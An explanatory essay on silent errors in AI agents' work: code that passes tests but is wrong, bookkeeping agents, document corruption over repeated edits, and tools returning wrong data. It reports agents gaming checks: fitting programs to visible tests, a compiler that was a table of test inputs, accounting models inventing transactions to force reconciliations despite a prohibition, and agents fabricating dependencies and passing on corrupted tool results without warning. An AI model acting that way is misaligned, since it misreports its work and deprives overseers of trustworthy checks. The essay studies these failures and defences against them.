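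Maintainers sometimes object to latent errors that no test of current behaviour could find. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output today is the same as if every line went through the function, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the remaining lines will still appear on the screen.

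Reviewers seem to know that passing tests are limited evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed continuous integration, without further explanation. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated an AI change lower than a human one and 21 rated it higher. This was the largest gap for any type of change, even though existing tests should be most useful for refactoring, since every test that passed before should still pass. Respondents only reported what they would do, and they may act differently when many changes are waiting for review.

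### Where the expected values come from

A test can only compare a program's behavior with what the test's author expected. Whoever wrote the 25-row test was thinking of a partly filled last page and did not consider a full one. Tests that come with a human fix have the same limitation, because their authors wrote them to confirm that fix and had no reason to anticipate mistakes in other solutions.

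Developers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. High coverage is weaker evidence that a program is correct than it appears, because a test can run a line without checking its result. For example, a test that exports 30 rows but checks only that a file exists can run a faulty line and still pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which audits 33 studies and benchmarks, makes the same distinction between running code and checking it. It also describes an older experiment on PHP, a programming language, in which the patched version of PHP helped run the tests used to evaluate it.

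When an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose an agent exporting a 30-row orders table mistakes the last order for a total and leaves it out. Its function will return 29 rows, and its test will expect 29. An agent may also copy the 29 from its function's output into the test as the correct answer. Either way, the test will fail once someone fixes the function. Wu and colleagues point out that a new test can exercise more of a program while still depending on the misreading that produced the bad patch.

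FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the old code and requires them to fail. This catches tests that would pass no matter what the agent did. It would not catch the test that expects 29 rows, because that test also fails on a program with no export function.

### When training rewards a pass

Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. For code, the reward often depends on passing tests, since a computer can check that easily. Training then reinforces whatever led to a pass, whether or not the program was correct. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

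*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists examples from software tasks, such as code that checks for a test's sample inputs, file names or expected text and treats them specially. In one case, an agent working on the PHP date library Carbon wrote its logic to fit a configuration it had seen in the tests.

At the company Weco AI, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far agents fit their programs to the tests they can see. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping data one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The specification tells the agent that people will use the features together, so a correct program should pass both sets. The researchers then calculate:

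gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. Large gaps were more common in larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. One agent's compiler was actually a 2,900-line table of the test inputs.

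Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. A table of memorised inputs is a deliberate trick or close to it, but an agent whose joining and grouping features don't work together may just have designed the database badly. More capable models had smaller gaps, which is easier to explain if part of the gap is ordinary incompetence. The distinction matters for training, but less to a supervisor, who sees the tests pass in either case.

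### Hidden tests and planted faults

Hidden tests are an obvious remedy, and SpecBench shows how much they can reveal. But if a developer tells the agent which hidden test failed, the agent can fit its next attempt to that test, so the developer needs a fresh set for the final check. Hidden tests also have to be based on the requirements rather than the agent's code, or they may repeat the code's assumptions.

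Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the test suite after each one. If every test still passes, the suite cannot detect that fault. In the export function, the tool might change the 9 on the faulty line to an 8. The 25-row test would still pass, so the developer learns that no test checks full pages. The developer then writes a test with 30 rows, expects 30 and gets 29, which reveals the original error on that line.

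Yu and colleagues found that adding tests to catch planted faults helped much more than adding tests to run more lines of code. Their initial AI-written tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised the number only to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject those, which raised it to 251.

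In 53 of the 500 tasks, the stronger tests checked for details of the reference solution that a correct patch might not share, and the researchers had to fix those tests by hand. SWE-ABS and TestJack also need a correct solution to compare with, which a developer who has just asked an agent for a new feature doesn't have. Ordinary mutation testing needs only the program and its tests, but developers waste some time on planted changes that don't affect the program's behaviour.

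### Properties, static analysis and proof

In property-based testing, the developer states an invariant, and a tool checks it against many generated inputs. For the export function, the invariant could be that the file contains the same orders as the database, in the same order. The developer doesn't have to think of testing full pages. If the tool tries 100 random row counts, and one count in ten triggers the error, the chance of missing it is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The tool would miss a fault that only one count in 10,000 triggers 99% of the time, so these tools usually also try inputs that are likely to cause errors, such as an empty list. The method works well when the invariant is easy to state, as it is here, and less well for a task like "make the report clearer".

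Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find errors that no ordinary input would trigger. In the Tampere study, Bandit flagged vulnerabilities in patches that had passed every test, though about a third of the flagged patches were false alarms. Bai and colleagues also cite research on cloud configuration files in which a notable share of AI-written repairs passed the checks but left the security problem in place, and the scanner did not detect it. Such tools mostly look for patterns that are suspicious in any program. Using a 9 where a 10 belongs is not one of them, so a scanner would probably miss the error behind the lost order.

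Formal proof can rule out an error for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. The developer writes a precise specification, and a program checks a mathematical argument that the code satisfies it. An attempt to prove that the export function always returns as many rows as it receives would fail at the faulty line, because the two counts, 9 and 10, differ.

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. A function that wrote the first order 30 times would also return the right number of rows, so the specification has to require the same orders in the same sequence. Even then, the shop's accountant may have wanted cancelled orders left out. If nobody told the agent, the code can pass its tests and be proven to meet the specification while still including those orders, and the accountant may be the first to notice, some time after release.

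## AI agents that keep accounts and edit records

Bookkeepers dealt with silent errors long before anyone tested software. A wrong figure in a ledger doesn't cause a crash, so bookkeepers developed routine checks that compare one record with another. Companies are now giving AI agents access to the same ledgers, and those checks provide much of the feedback on the agents' work that visible errors would otherwise give.

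### What each check catches

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with total debits equal to total credits. If a company pays $80 for paper, its office expenses rise by $80 and its bank balance falls by $80. A bookkeeper who enters $80 on one side and $800 on the other will soon find the mistake, because the totals won't match. But if the bookkeeper enters $800 on both sides, or charges the paper to the travel budget, the books still balance, so balancing them doesn't reveal either error.

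Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same facts and explaining every difference. Most often, someone compares the ledger's bank account with the bank's own statement. This reveals payments that nobody recorded, payments recorded twice, and wrong amounts, such as 800 entered instead of 80. Some differences are harmless, such as a customer's payment that has not yet reached the bank. The statement does not show what the company bought, so reconciliation can't reveal that a purchase of paper was recorded in the travel budget.

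A control total is a figure that someone calculates before a batch of records is processed and compares with the result afterwards. If a clerk hands over 212 invoices worth $48,310, the ledger should gain 212 invoices worth $48,310. The count reveals lost or duplicated records, such as the coronavirus cases that Public Health England's spreadsheets dropped. The sum reveals most altered amounts, but neither figure reveals an invoice that was already wrong when the clerk handed it over.

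An audit trail is a protected record of who or what changed a value, when, and what the value was before and after. People can use it to trace a suspected error to its source and find the earlier value, but it does not show which entries are wrong.

### A subscription that reconciles perfectly

Suppose a company pays $1,200 on 1 January for a year's use of a program. Accrual accounting assigns costs to the period they relate to, so each month should show a $100 expense. To do this, a bookkeeper records the $1,200 as a prepaid expense, which is an asset, and then moves $100 of it into expenses every month. Suppose an agent instead books the whole $1,200 as a January expense.

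If an agent records a $1,200 payment for twelve months of service entirely as a January expense, January's expenses will be $1,100 too high and those of each of the next eleven months will be $100 too low. The debit still equals the credit, the ledger and the bank statement both show $1,200 leaving the account, and the number of invoices is right. The audit trail correctly records that the agent made the entry.

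| At the end of | Expense booked so far | Correct expense so far | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $1,200 | $100 | $1,100 |
| June | $1,200 | $600 | $600 |
| December | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |

By the end of December the error no longer affects the year's total, so someone who looks only at annual figures will never find it. By then, a manager may already have cut spending because of January's results. If the company had paid on 1 October instead, its annual expenses would be $900 too high.

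To catch this error, someone has to compare the entry with a record of the service period, such as the invoice or the contract. Comparing January with earlier months would also help, because it would show a jump in software costs. People sometimes make the same entry on purpose, and UC Davis lists recording transactions in the wrong period among its examples of fraud.

### Closing a real company's books

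In July 2025, the accounting-software firm Penrose published AccountingBench, a test in which AI models had to close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, one month after another. Closing the books means completing the month's entries and showing that the ledger agrees with outside evidence, such as bank statements and what customers owe. The test used a year of data from the services that handled the company's payments, cards, payroll and banking. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

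Members of the Penrose team described the set-up in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces. The models could query the database, run Python code and build new tools. The ledger already contained eight months of transactions, so a model could look up how the company had treated similar transactions. The team cleared each model's working context every month, but the model could still retrieve its earlier decisions and comments. Each model also had to pass reconciliation checks, which required it to identify the transactions behind any difference between the ledger and a statement.

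Claude 4 and Grok 4 did best, and their results were comparable to the CPA's for the first few months. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's after the first month but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that some other models could not close the books for even one month. It also describes models making the mistake in the subscription example by reverting to cash-basis accounting, which records costs when money changes hands.

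The figures come from one company's books, and Penrose charted only the most accurate of three runs, so a typical run was presumably worse. Penrose also has a commercial interest in the subject, because there is more demand for specialised products if general-purpose models fail at accounting. Its announcement suggested that models with "targeted post-training" might replace people in this work.

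### How the errors grew

The models started with clean balances and plenty of precedents. They then had to build on their own work, because each month's opening balance is the previous month's closing balance:

closing balance = opening balance + money in − money out

If January's closing balance is $5,000 too high, every later month's will be too until someone posts a correction. In one case, a model's opening bank balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models tended to do nothing about such gaps, or to make a rough first pass without removing duplicate transactions. The wrong balances then made the next month's discrepancies harder to understand.

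Models also stopped using useful tools. When a piece of code failed two or three times, Claude often didn't use it again that session. In a couple of early runs, Claude fixed the bug but never ran the corrected code.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in data analysis. It gave models long series of related questions and classified their wrong answers. Between 52% and 69% of the errors, depending on the model, came from the length of the task. The most common of these were "cascade errors", in which the current step was correct but started from an earlier wrong result, so checking that step alone would not reveal the error.

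### What models did when the accounts would not reconcile

The AccountingBench models kept passing the reconciliation checks even as their books increasingly diverged from the CPA's. Penrose found that the models sometimes invented transactions, or brought in unrelated ones, to make the numbers match. One model wrote in its working notes that the sign errors were too complex, then added, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference."

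Human bookkeepers also add entries to force accounts to balance, which accountants call plug entries. An honest bookkeeper labels the entry as an unexplained difference, whereas inventing a sale or payment replaces a visible discrepancy with a silent error.

Penrose's instructions explicitly prohibited gaming the checks. This made the behaviour less frequent at first, but the models eventually ignored the prohibition. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found something similar in more recent agents that install software. When a component was missing, some created a replacement so that the tests would pass. Instructions against this reduced the fabrication but did not prevent it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small.

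### Newer models

Models have improved greatly since July 2025, but apparently nobody has published a repeat of the year-long test. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor, with 160 separate tasks set in ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks, planted contradictions in the files, and listed an average of 13.7 criteria for each answer. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, the highest score among nine models. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts, but no model got more than 2.6% completely right in all eight. The models did worst on schedules and accruals, the category that includes spreading a cost over the right months. Fable 5 scored 51.0% there and 59.4% on reconciliation.

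Models now do better than people on simpler work. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified, well-defined versions of four such tasks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes. But a model that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so the result doesn't show that the model is reliable enough for a year of bookkeeping.

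Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Mercor, which ran both tests, sells expert-made data and evaluations to AI developers, and Ramp, its partner on the first test, sells an accounting agent. The accounting-software company Digits reports in *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* that leading models classified 2,000 transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants, and that its own product was more accurate than either.

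The remaining errors are often ones that double entry can't detect. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), models turned evidence about cryptocurrency transactions into ledger entries. With the best of three attempts counted, quantities were right in 100% of cases and amounts in 97.8%. But no model produced a fully correct entry within three attempts in more than 56.78% of cases. Most mistakes involved choosing the wrong account or leaving out a necessary line.

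A model's summary can also be inconsistent with the entries it wrote. *FinBalance* (2026) asked models for journal entries and a balance sheet, and used an ordinary program to calculate a second balance sheet from the entries. The two balance sheets often differed. Having a program calculate the totals is an easy way to remove this kind of error, but the program will still include any wrong entries in its totals.

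### When the agent can alter the records

A reconciliation difference can disappear because someone found the mistake or because someone changed a number to make the accounts agree. The check is useful as long as it is hard to force agreement this way. Suppose a company's books are right in 80 months out of 100, and the check misses two of the 20 wrong months. Of the 82 months that pass, 80 are right, or about 98%. If an agent can post whatever entry makes the accounts agree, and does so until 18 of the 20 wrong months pass, then 98 months pass and only about 82% of them are right. Since 80% of all months are right anyway, a pass then gives the company little new information.

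The Penrose team pointed out that accounting suits reinforcement learning because intermediate checks can supply rewards during training. But if an invented payment makes the accounts agree, training could reinforce it as readily as a real correction, as can happen with coding models rewarded for passing tests. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models also sometimes give the expected value without doing the work.

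One remedy is to have a separate program fetch the statement directly from the bank, store it where the agent can read but not change it, and compare it with the ledger. The agent can still post a false entry, but the comparison will catch a payment that never happened. It won't catch a false explanation of a real payment, which someone has to check against invoices and contracts from suppliers.

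Separation of duties means that the person who prepares a transaction cannot also approve it. UC Davis advises that at least two people take part in every transaction, and that the approver review the supporting documents and know enough to judge them. *The Fabricator*, an Australian government guide to fraud by people who invent records, similarly recommends reconciling two sets of records and letting only the appropriate decision-maker approve a request. A second agent running on the same model would be a poor substitute for the second person, for the same reason it makes a poor reviewer of code.

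*Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms*, in Accounting Today, describes a Ramp agent that presents a plan, drafts the entry after someone approves the plan, and posts it after an accountant approves the draft. The agent then writes a note on how to handle the same task for that client next month. The note saves time, but if the accountant overlooks a subscription booked to the wrong month, the agent may repeat the error the next month because the earlier entry was approved.

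An append-only log lets people and programs add records but not change or delete old ones. An agent that wants to correct an entry has to post a reversal and then a new entry, so the mistake and the correction both remain visible. If a system the agent doesn't control writes the log, the agent can't quietly change last November's entries to make this month's accounts agree, though it can still add a false transaction.

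Checking more often also helps. *Building an AI native finance function* says OpenAI's finance team aims for a "zero-day close", which would give the company's leaders reconciled figures in real time. Reconciling daily instead of every 30 days cuts the average wait to catch a mismatched amount from 15 days to half a day, and the number of such errors in the ledger falls in proportion. Neither schedule would catch the January subscription, and real-time reporting would show managers the misleading expense figure sooner.

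### Documents that change a little with every edit

Many records have no copy at another institution. A recipe, a parts list or a small charity's ledger may exist in a single file, and an agent that edits one part can damage another. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research measured how much of a document survives repeated editing. They tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, ranging from Python code to music notation.

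The study used round trips because it is difficult to mark thousands of edited documents without a correct version of each. In a round trip, a model is told to transform a document and then, in a new session, to reverse the change. One document was the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model had to split it into files by type of expense and then merge them into one file in date order. If both steps are correct, the result has the same content as the original.

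A program then compares the two versions by content rather than wording. For a recipe, replacing 200 g of butter with 0.2 kg costs nothing, while replacing it with 800 g lowers the score severely. Each run consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits. These are the average scores for four of the models, where 100 means that nothing was lost:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden loss of 10 points or more |
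|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Python was the only field in which most models scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. In a longer experiment, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 edits.

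About 80% of the total loss came from sudden failures, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Models completed some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one round trip in ten causes the damage and a supervisor examines two of the ten at random, the chance of picking the bad one is 20%.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting records would catch many of the deletions but miss most of these errors. In a ledger, checking the sum of the amounts would catch a changed amount but not a changed date or payee.

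Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. The researchers describe the set-up as basic, and the models often wrote out whole files again instead of using code to make small changes. An agent that can replace a single line is less likely to damage the others, so the results may overstate the risk from better-designed agents. The tasks were also demanding, and asking an agent to correct a single date should cause much less damage.

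In other respects the test is lenient. The documents were short, and GPT-5.4 did worse on longer ones. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. A model can also earn a high score by making only part of a change, because a partial change is easier to reverse. The models date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the test and scored nearly five times as high.

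The researchers could measure the damage because each document was supposed to return to its original state. In ordinary work the document is supposed to change, so a user can't treat every difference between the two versions as an error. The user can instead compare only the parts that should have stayed the same. If an agent has to update the March entries, a program can check that the entries for every other month haven't changed.

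### Restoring a record

To restore a record, someone has to know which value is wrong and what it was before. If an agent reorders the sections of a report and saves over the old file, the original order is lost. Laban and colleagues made many such edits reversible by having the model write the information that would otherwise be lost to a separate file. An audit trail does the same for a ledger by keeping the old value next to the new one. However, the agent should not write the audit trail itself, since an agent that corrupts a document may also corrupt the trail.

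Correcting a wrong value becomes harder once other work depends on it. Suppose that on 3 March an agent mistakenly changes a supplier's invoice from $1,200 to $2,100. If a bookkeeper notices that afternoon, retyping the old amount fixes the error. But suppose the bookkeeper doesn't notice until 20 April. By then, a payment program has sent the supplier $2,100, on 5 March, and an accountant has used the March figures in a tax return, earlier in April.

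The company could restore its ledger from a backup made on 2 March, but that would also remove seven weeks of genuine entries, including the record that $2,100 left the bank. It could then re-enter everything except the mistake. This works for entries that only record outside events, such as customers' payments, but the payment to the supplier really happened, even though it resulted from the mistake, so its record has to stay. It is usually better to keep the existing entries and post a correction that reduces expenses by $900 and records that the supplier owes the company $900. A program can then recalculate the balances in seconds, but someone still has to get the $900 back and amend the tax return.

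An invented entry can also make a later correction look like a mistake. Suppose a $3,000 payment from a customer is missing from the ledger, and an agent invents a $3,000 sale to make the bank account reconcile. When a bookkeeper later finds the real payment and records it, the ledger will show $3,000 too much. The bookkeeper may then be tempted to undo the correct entry instead of the false one.

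An ordinary audit trail shows who changed the supplier's invoice, but not which programs and people used the wrong amount afterwards. *Crypto Accounting Bench* recommends that companies using such agents record provenance, meaning where each figure came from, and also have human review, access controls, reconciliation and the ability to roll changes back. With provenance records, the bookkeeper can list the entries that used the $2,100, so nobody has to go through every payment and report since 3 March.

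## Tools that return wrong data without an error message

An agent learns most of what it knows about a task from tools, such as database queries and web searches, so it can make every edit correctly and still be wrong because of what it read. Many tools are application programming interfaces (APIs), which take a request in a fixed format and return data with a status code. In a silent tool failure, the API returns code 200, which means the request succeeded, along with well-formed data that don't answer the request. Once the agent passes these data on, they become a silent error in its own work.

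In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. They searched it for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the service's own spellings, "vp" and "51,200", they got 28,417 results. With "vice_president" they got none. With "51-200" they got 160,884, exactly as many as with no limit on company size, so the service had evidently ignored the limit. Every response had the HTTP status 200 (success). A careful reader may be suspicious of zero results, but 160,884 looks like an ordinary answer.

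### Faults in 15 public interfaces

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, looked for silent failures in 15 public interfaces that researchers use, including those of GitHub and the gene database NCBI. They requested a count without a filter, then with the correct filter, and then with two or three plausible wrong names for that filter. If a wrong name returned exactly the unfiltered count without an error, the interface had ignored the filter. They also tried typos in a filter's value, such as a bad year, and asked for more records per page than the interface allows.

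| Mistake in the request | Interfaces that reported success anyway | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter name | 10 of 15 ignored the filter | ChEMBL, a chemistry database, counted 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225 |
| Typo in a filter's value | 3 of 14 ignored the filter | Europe PMC, a literature database, returned counts 19 to 40 times too large |
| Too many records per page | 6 of 14 returned a shorter page | GitHub returned fewer records than requested |

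Eleven of the 15 interfaces had at least one of these faults. The figures describe how interfaces handle a mistake and don't measure how often agents make one.

### Checking a count against its parts

A wrong count looks the same as a right one, so Dip and colleagues wrote software that tests each count with extra queries. Suppose a catalogue lists 400 tissue samples, of which 250 passed quality control, and 90 of those 250 come from tumours. (These numbers are made up.) An agent asks how many samples passed and come from tumours. Every sample that passed either comes from a tumour or doesn't, so this invariant must hold:

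passed and tumour + passed and not tumour = passed

With correct data, the parts add up to the whole (90 + 160 = 250). If the interface ignores the tumour filter, it returns 250 for both the agent's question and "passed and not tumour". The parts then add up to 500 while the whole is 250, so at least one of the counts must be wrong, but the software still can't determine the right answer.

The equation can also hold when the answer is wrong. If 140 of the 400 samples come from tumours and the interface ignores the quality filter instead, it returns 140 for the agent's question, 260 for "passed and not tumour" and 400 for "passed". The sum is correct, since 140 + 260 = 400. The software therefore has to repeat the test for the other condition:

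tumour and passed + tumour and not passed = tumour

The interface returns 140 for all three, and 140 + 140 is not 140. A question with three conditions takes six extra queries.

Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, used the same idea to test database programs such as MySQL and SQLite. They found 175 bugs, including 77 logic bugs, which produce wrong results. They divide the whole into three parts because a condition can be true, false or unknown. If ten of the samples that passed have no recorded type, the two parts in the first equation add up to only 240, so a two-part check raises a false alarm about correct data. Dip and colleagues use the two-part version, so their check assumes that no values are missing.

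### Warnings, permission and enforcement

To see what agents do with such evidence, Dip and colleagues wrote 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. The catalogue returned only counts, so an agent could not spot a mistake by reading the records. They then made the catalogue faulty in six ways. In one it dropped the last filter, and in another it treated "and" as "or". Each fault occurred on every call, so asking again didn't help. They tested seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download:

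| Protection | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warning that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Software withholds the failed count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

A general warning barely helped. A prompt that described silent failures and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" still left 73.3% of answers wrong, because the agents had no information about which counts to doubt. A second AI model acting as a judge had the same difficulty when it lacked the results of the extra queries, and 70.8% of answers were wrong even when the software withheld every count the judge doubted.

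With those results, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. But when its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. They had noticed at least some of the warnings, since their stated confidence fell to 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 on runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A program that extracts only the number would miss this doubt, though a person reading the whole answer might notice it.

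Permission to abstain had the largest effect on how the agents responded to a warning. Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default, and they cite research suggesting that training and grading reward guessing over admitting ignorance. With permission to abstain, one model never gave a wrong answer, but another still did in 59% of faulty runs.

Enforcement takes the decision away from the model. The software repeats a failed query once and, if the count fails again, removes it from the response. It accepts a final answer only if the count came from a query that passed. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined. Removing the failed count matters, because when it stayed visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong even though the software still required a passing count. For one model, almost 25% were wrong. Agents often kept changing the query until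 one passed, then reported its result, which answered a different question.

Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, also failed without protection. Sol did worst and was wrong in 89.4% of faulty runs, but a warning cut this to 11.3%, and adding permission to abstain cut it to 2.3%. Even with both, Terra was wrong in 35.9% of faulty runs and Luna in 45.1%. Withholding the count left at most 1.4% wrong for any of the three. A warning therefore works for some models, but a supervisor would have to test each one to find out. Having the models run the check themselves was a poor substitute, because their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

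### The price of abstaining

An agent abstains when it declines to give a result it cannot support. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It accepts as abstention a clear report that a necessary tool has failed or that two sources disagree, but not working around the failure and presenting the result as complete. Abstaining gives the supervisor what J3016 calls a request to intervene, where there would otherwise be no signal.

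When a fault was present, withholding answers reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of the lost answers were probably right counts that the software rejected because the fault affected only its own extra queries. Dip and colleagues calculated what would happen if a quarter of tasks were faulty. Out of 100 questions, unprotected agents would answer about 90, with 68 right and 22 wrong. With withholding, they would answer about 67, with 65 right and 2 wrong. Withholding is worthwhile if a wrong count does any harm, but the supervisor still has to get the 33 missing answers some other way.

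The software could instead try to work out the correct count another way. This "auto-repair" gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs with the faults it was designed for, and wrong answers in 3.0%. The researchers then tested it on 216 tasks with six types of fault they had written after finishing the method. It returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified. A supervisor would have less reason to check those 49 than an unverified count.

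### What the checks miss

The 1.7% applies only to faults that the count check can detect. On the six later types of fault, withholding reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, and every remaining wrong answer came from a fault that satisfied the invariant. For example, an interface might match only the beginning of a word, so that a search for "tumor" also counts samples labelled "tumor-adjacent". A search for "not tumor" then leaves both out, and the two counts still add up to the total. The check also cannot detect that the agent forgot to include a condition.

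Someone also has to know an invariant that the data should satisfy. Dip and colleagues examined 84 documented operations in 13 public interfaces and found that 61 allowed an exact check. These included all 43 searches and lists, but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single record. If an agent asks for one customer's address, for example, there is no larger set of results to check the answer against.

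In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) derived likely invariants from correct responses, such as the rule that a price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, their software added a warning and a list of other tools to try. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate experiment, the gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools, which fits the finding that warnings alone change little. Dip and colleagues similarly found that 70.1% of answers were wrong after a warning alone, compared with 37.2% when the warning came with a recovery tip. Agents apparently make better use of a warning when it also gives them something else to try.

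Learned rules detect fewer unfamiliar faults. On faults modelled on real incidents, Panthi and Abdelfattah's software caught about 46% overall but only 22% of those hidden inside plausible text. False alarms also change what agents do. In 114 pairs of runs without a fault, five tasks succeeded only with the software on and five only with it off. Dip and colleagues therefore withhold a result only when an exact check fails, and give a warning when a learned check fails.

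Incomplete data are especially hard to detect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned partial data, agents stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access to a file. One agent received half the rows, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the full total was $48,750. The numbers it added were real, but it didn't know that any were missing. Instructing agents never to invent values reduced such answers when the tool gave an error, but not when it returned partial data, where the rate was 40%. Comparing the answer with the tool's output doesn't reveal this error, so the check needs a row count or total from another source.

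### Making the interface report the mistake

Some silent failures are easy to turn into ordinary errors. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine of the real interfaces, with one filter name changed. Unprotected agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. They then added a check that compared each request with the interface's published list of parameters and rejected unknown names before the request was sent. Wrong answers fell to 21.0%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent received an error and could rewrite the request. The full system, which included other checks, did no better.

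A list of parameter names doesn't help catch a wrong value. In another test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, and every answer was wrong despite the parameter check. A different check, which involves changing a filter's value to test whether the count changes, helped cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but almost all the other answers became "cannot be determined".

Publishers can prevent many of these mistakes by listing the permitted values in a form that software can read. Li and colleagues sent malformed requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 requests that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule given only in a written description failed silently. In one case, models chose an unusable value in all 88 attempts when the description gave a single example of a permitted value, and in none of 89 when the machine-readable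 description included the full list. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose service they used to send the requests, but they have published the records of each call.

Interfaces can also report which filters they applied. A draft of release 5 of FHIR, a health data exchange standard from the standards body HL7, requires servers to return the search parameters they actually used, which client programs are meant to check where necessary. An agent or its software could then detect a missing filter without sending six more queries.

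### A second source of information

When an automated car's camera misses a pedestrian, the driver may still see the pedestrian through the windscreen, because the driver's view doesn't depend on the camera. An agent often has no source of information besides the tool. In the catalogue test, sending every query twice and using the second response left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as with no protection. The count check's extra queries go to the same interface, so they can expose contradictions but not false records that agree with each other. To catch those, the software needs an independent record, as when an accountant compares a ledger with the bank's statement.

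Agents can sometimes check a tool's output against what the model already knows or can work out, but they often defer to the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models arithmetic problems and altered the numbers that a code-running tool returned. On problems that the models could solve without the tool, they still reported the altered result 33.5% of the time. Two models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong result, and contained the correct value in 64% to 73% of those runs. Across the arithmetic and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated corrupted data included a warning to the user.

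Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted 40.2% of altered arithmetic results when they came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the same results came in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent could use tools, so the researchers can't attribute the whole gap to trust in tools. Still, the models could evidently reject most of the wrong numbers.

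## Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant agent

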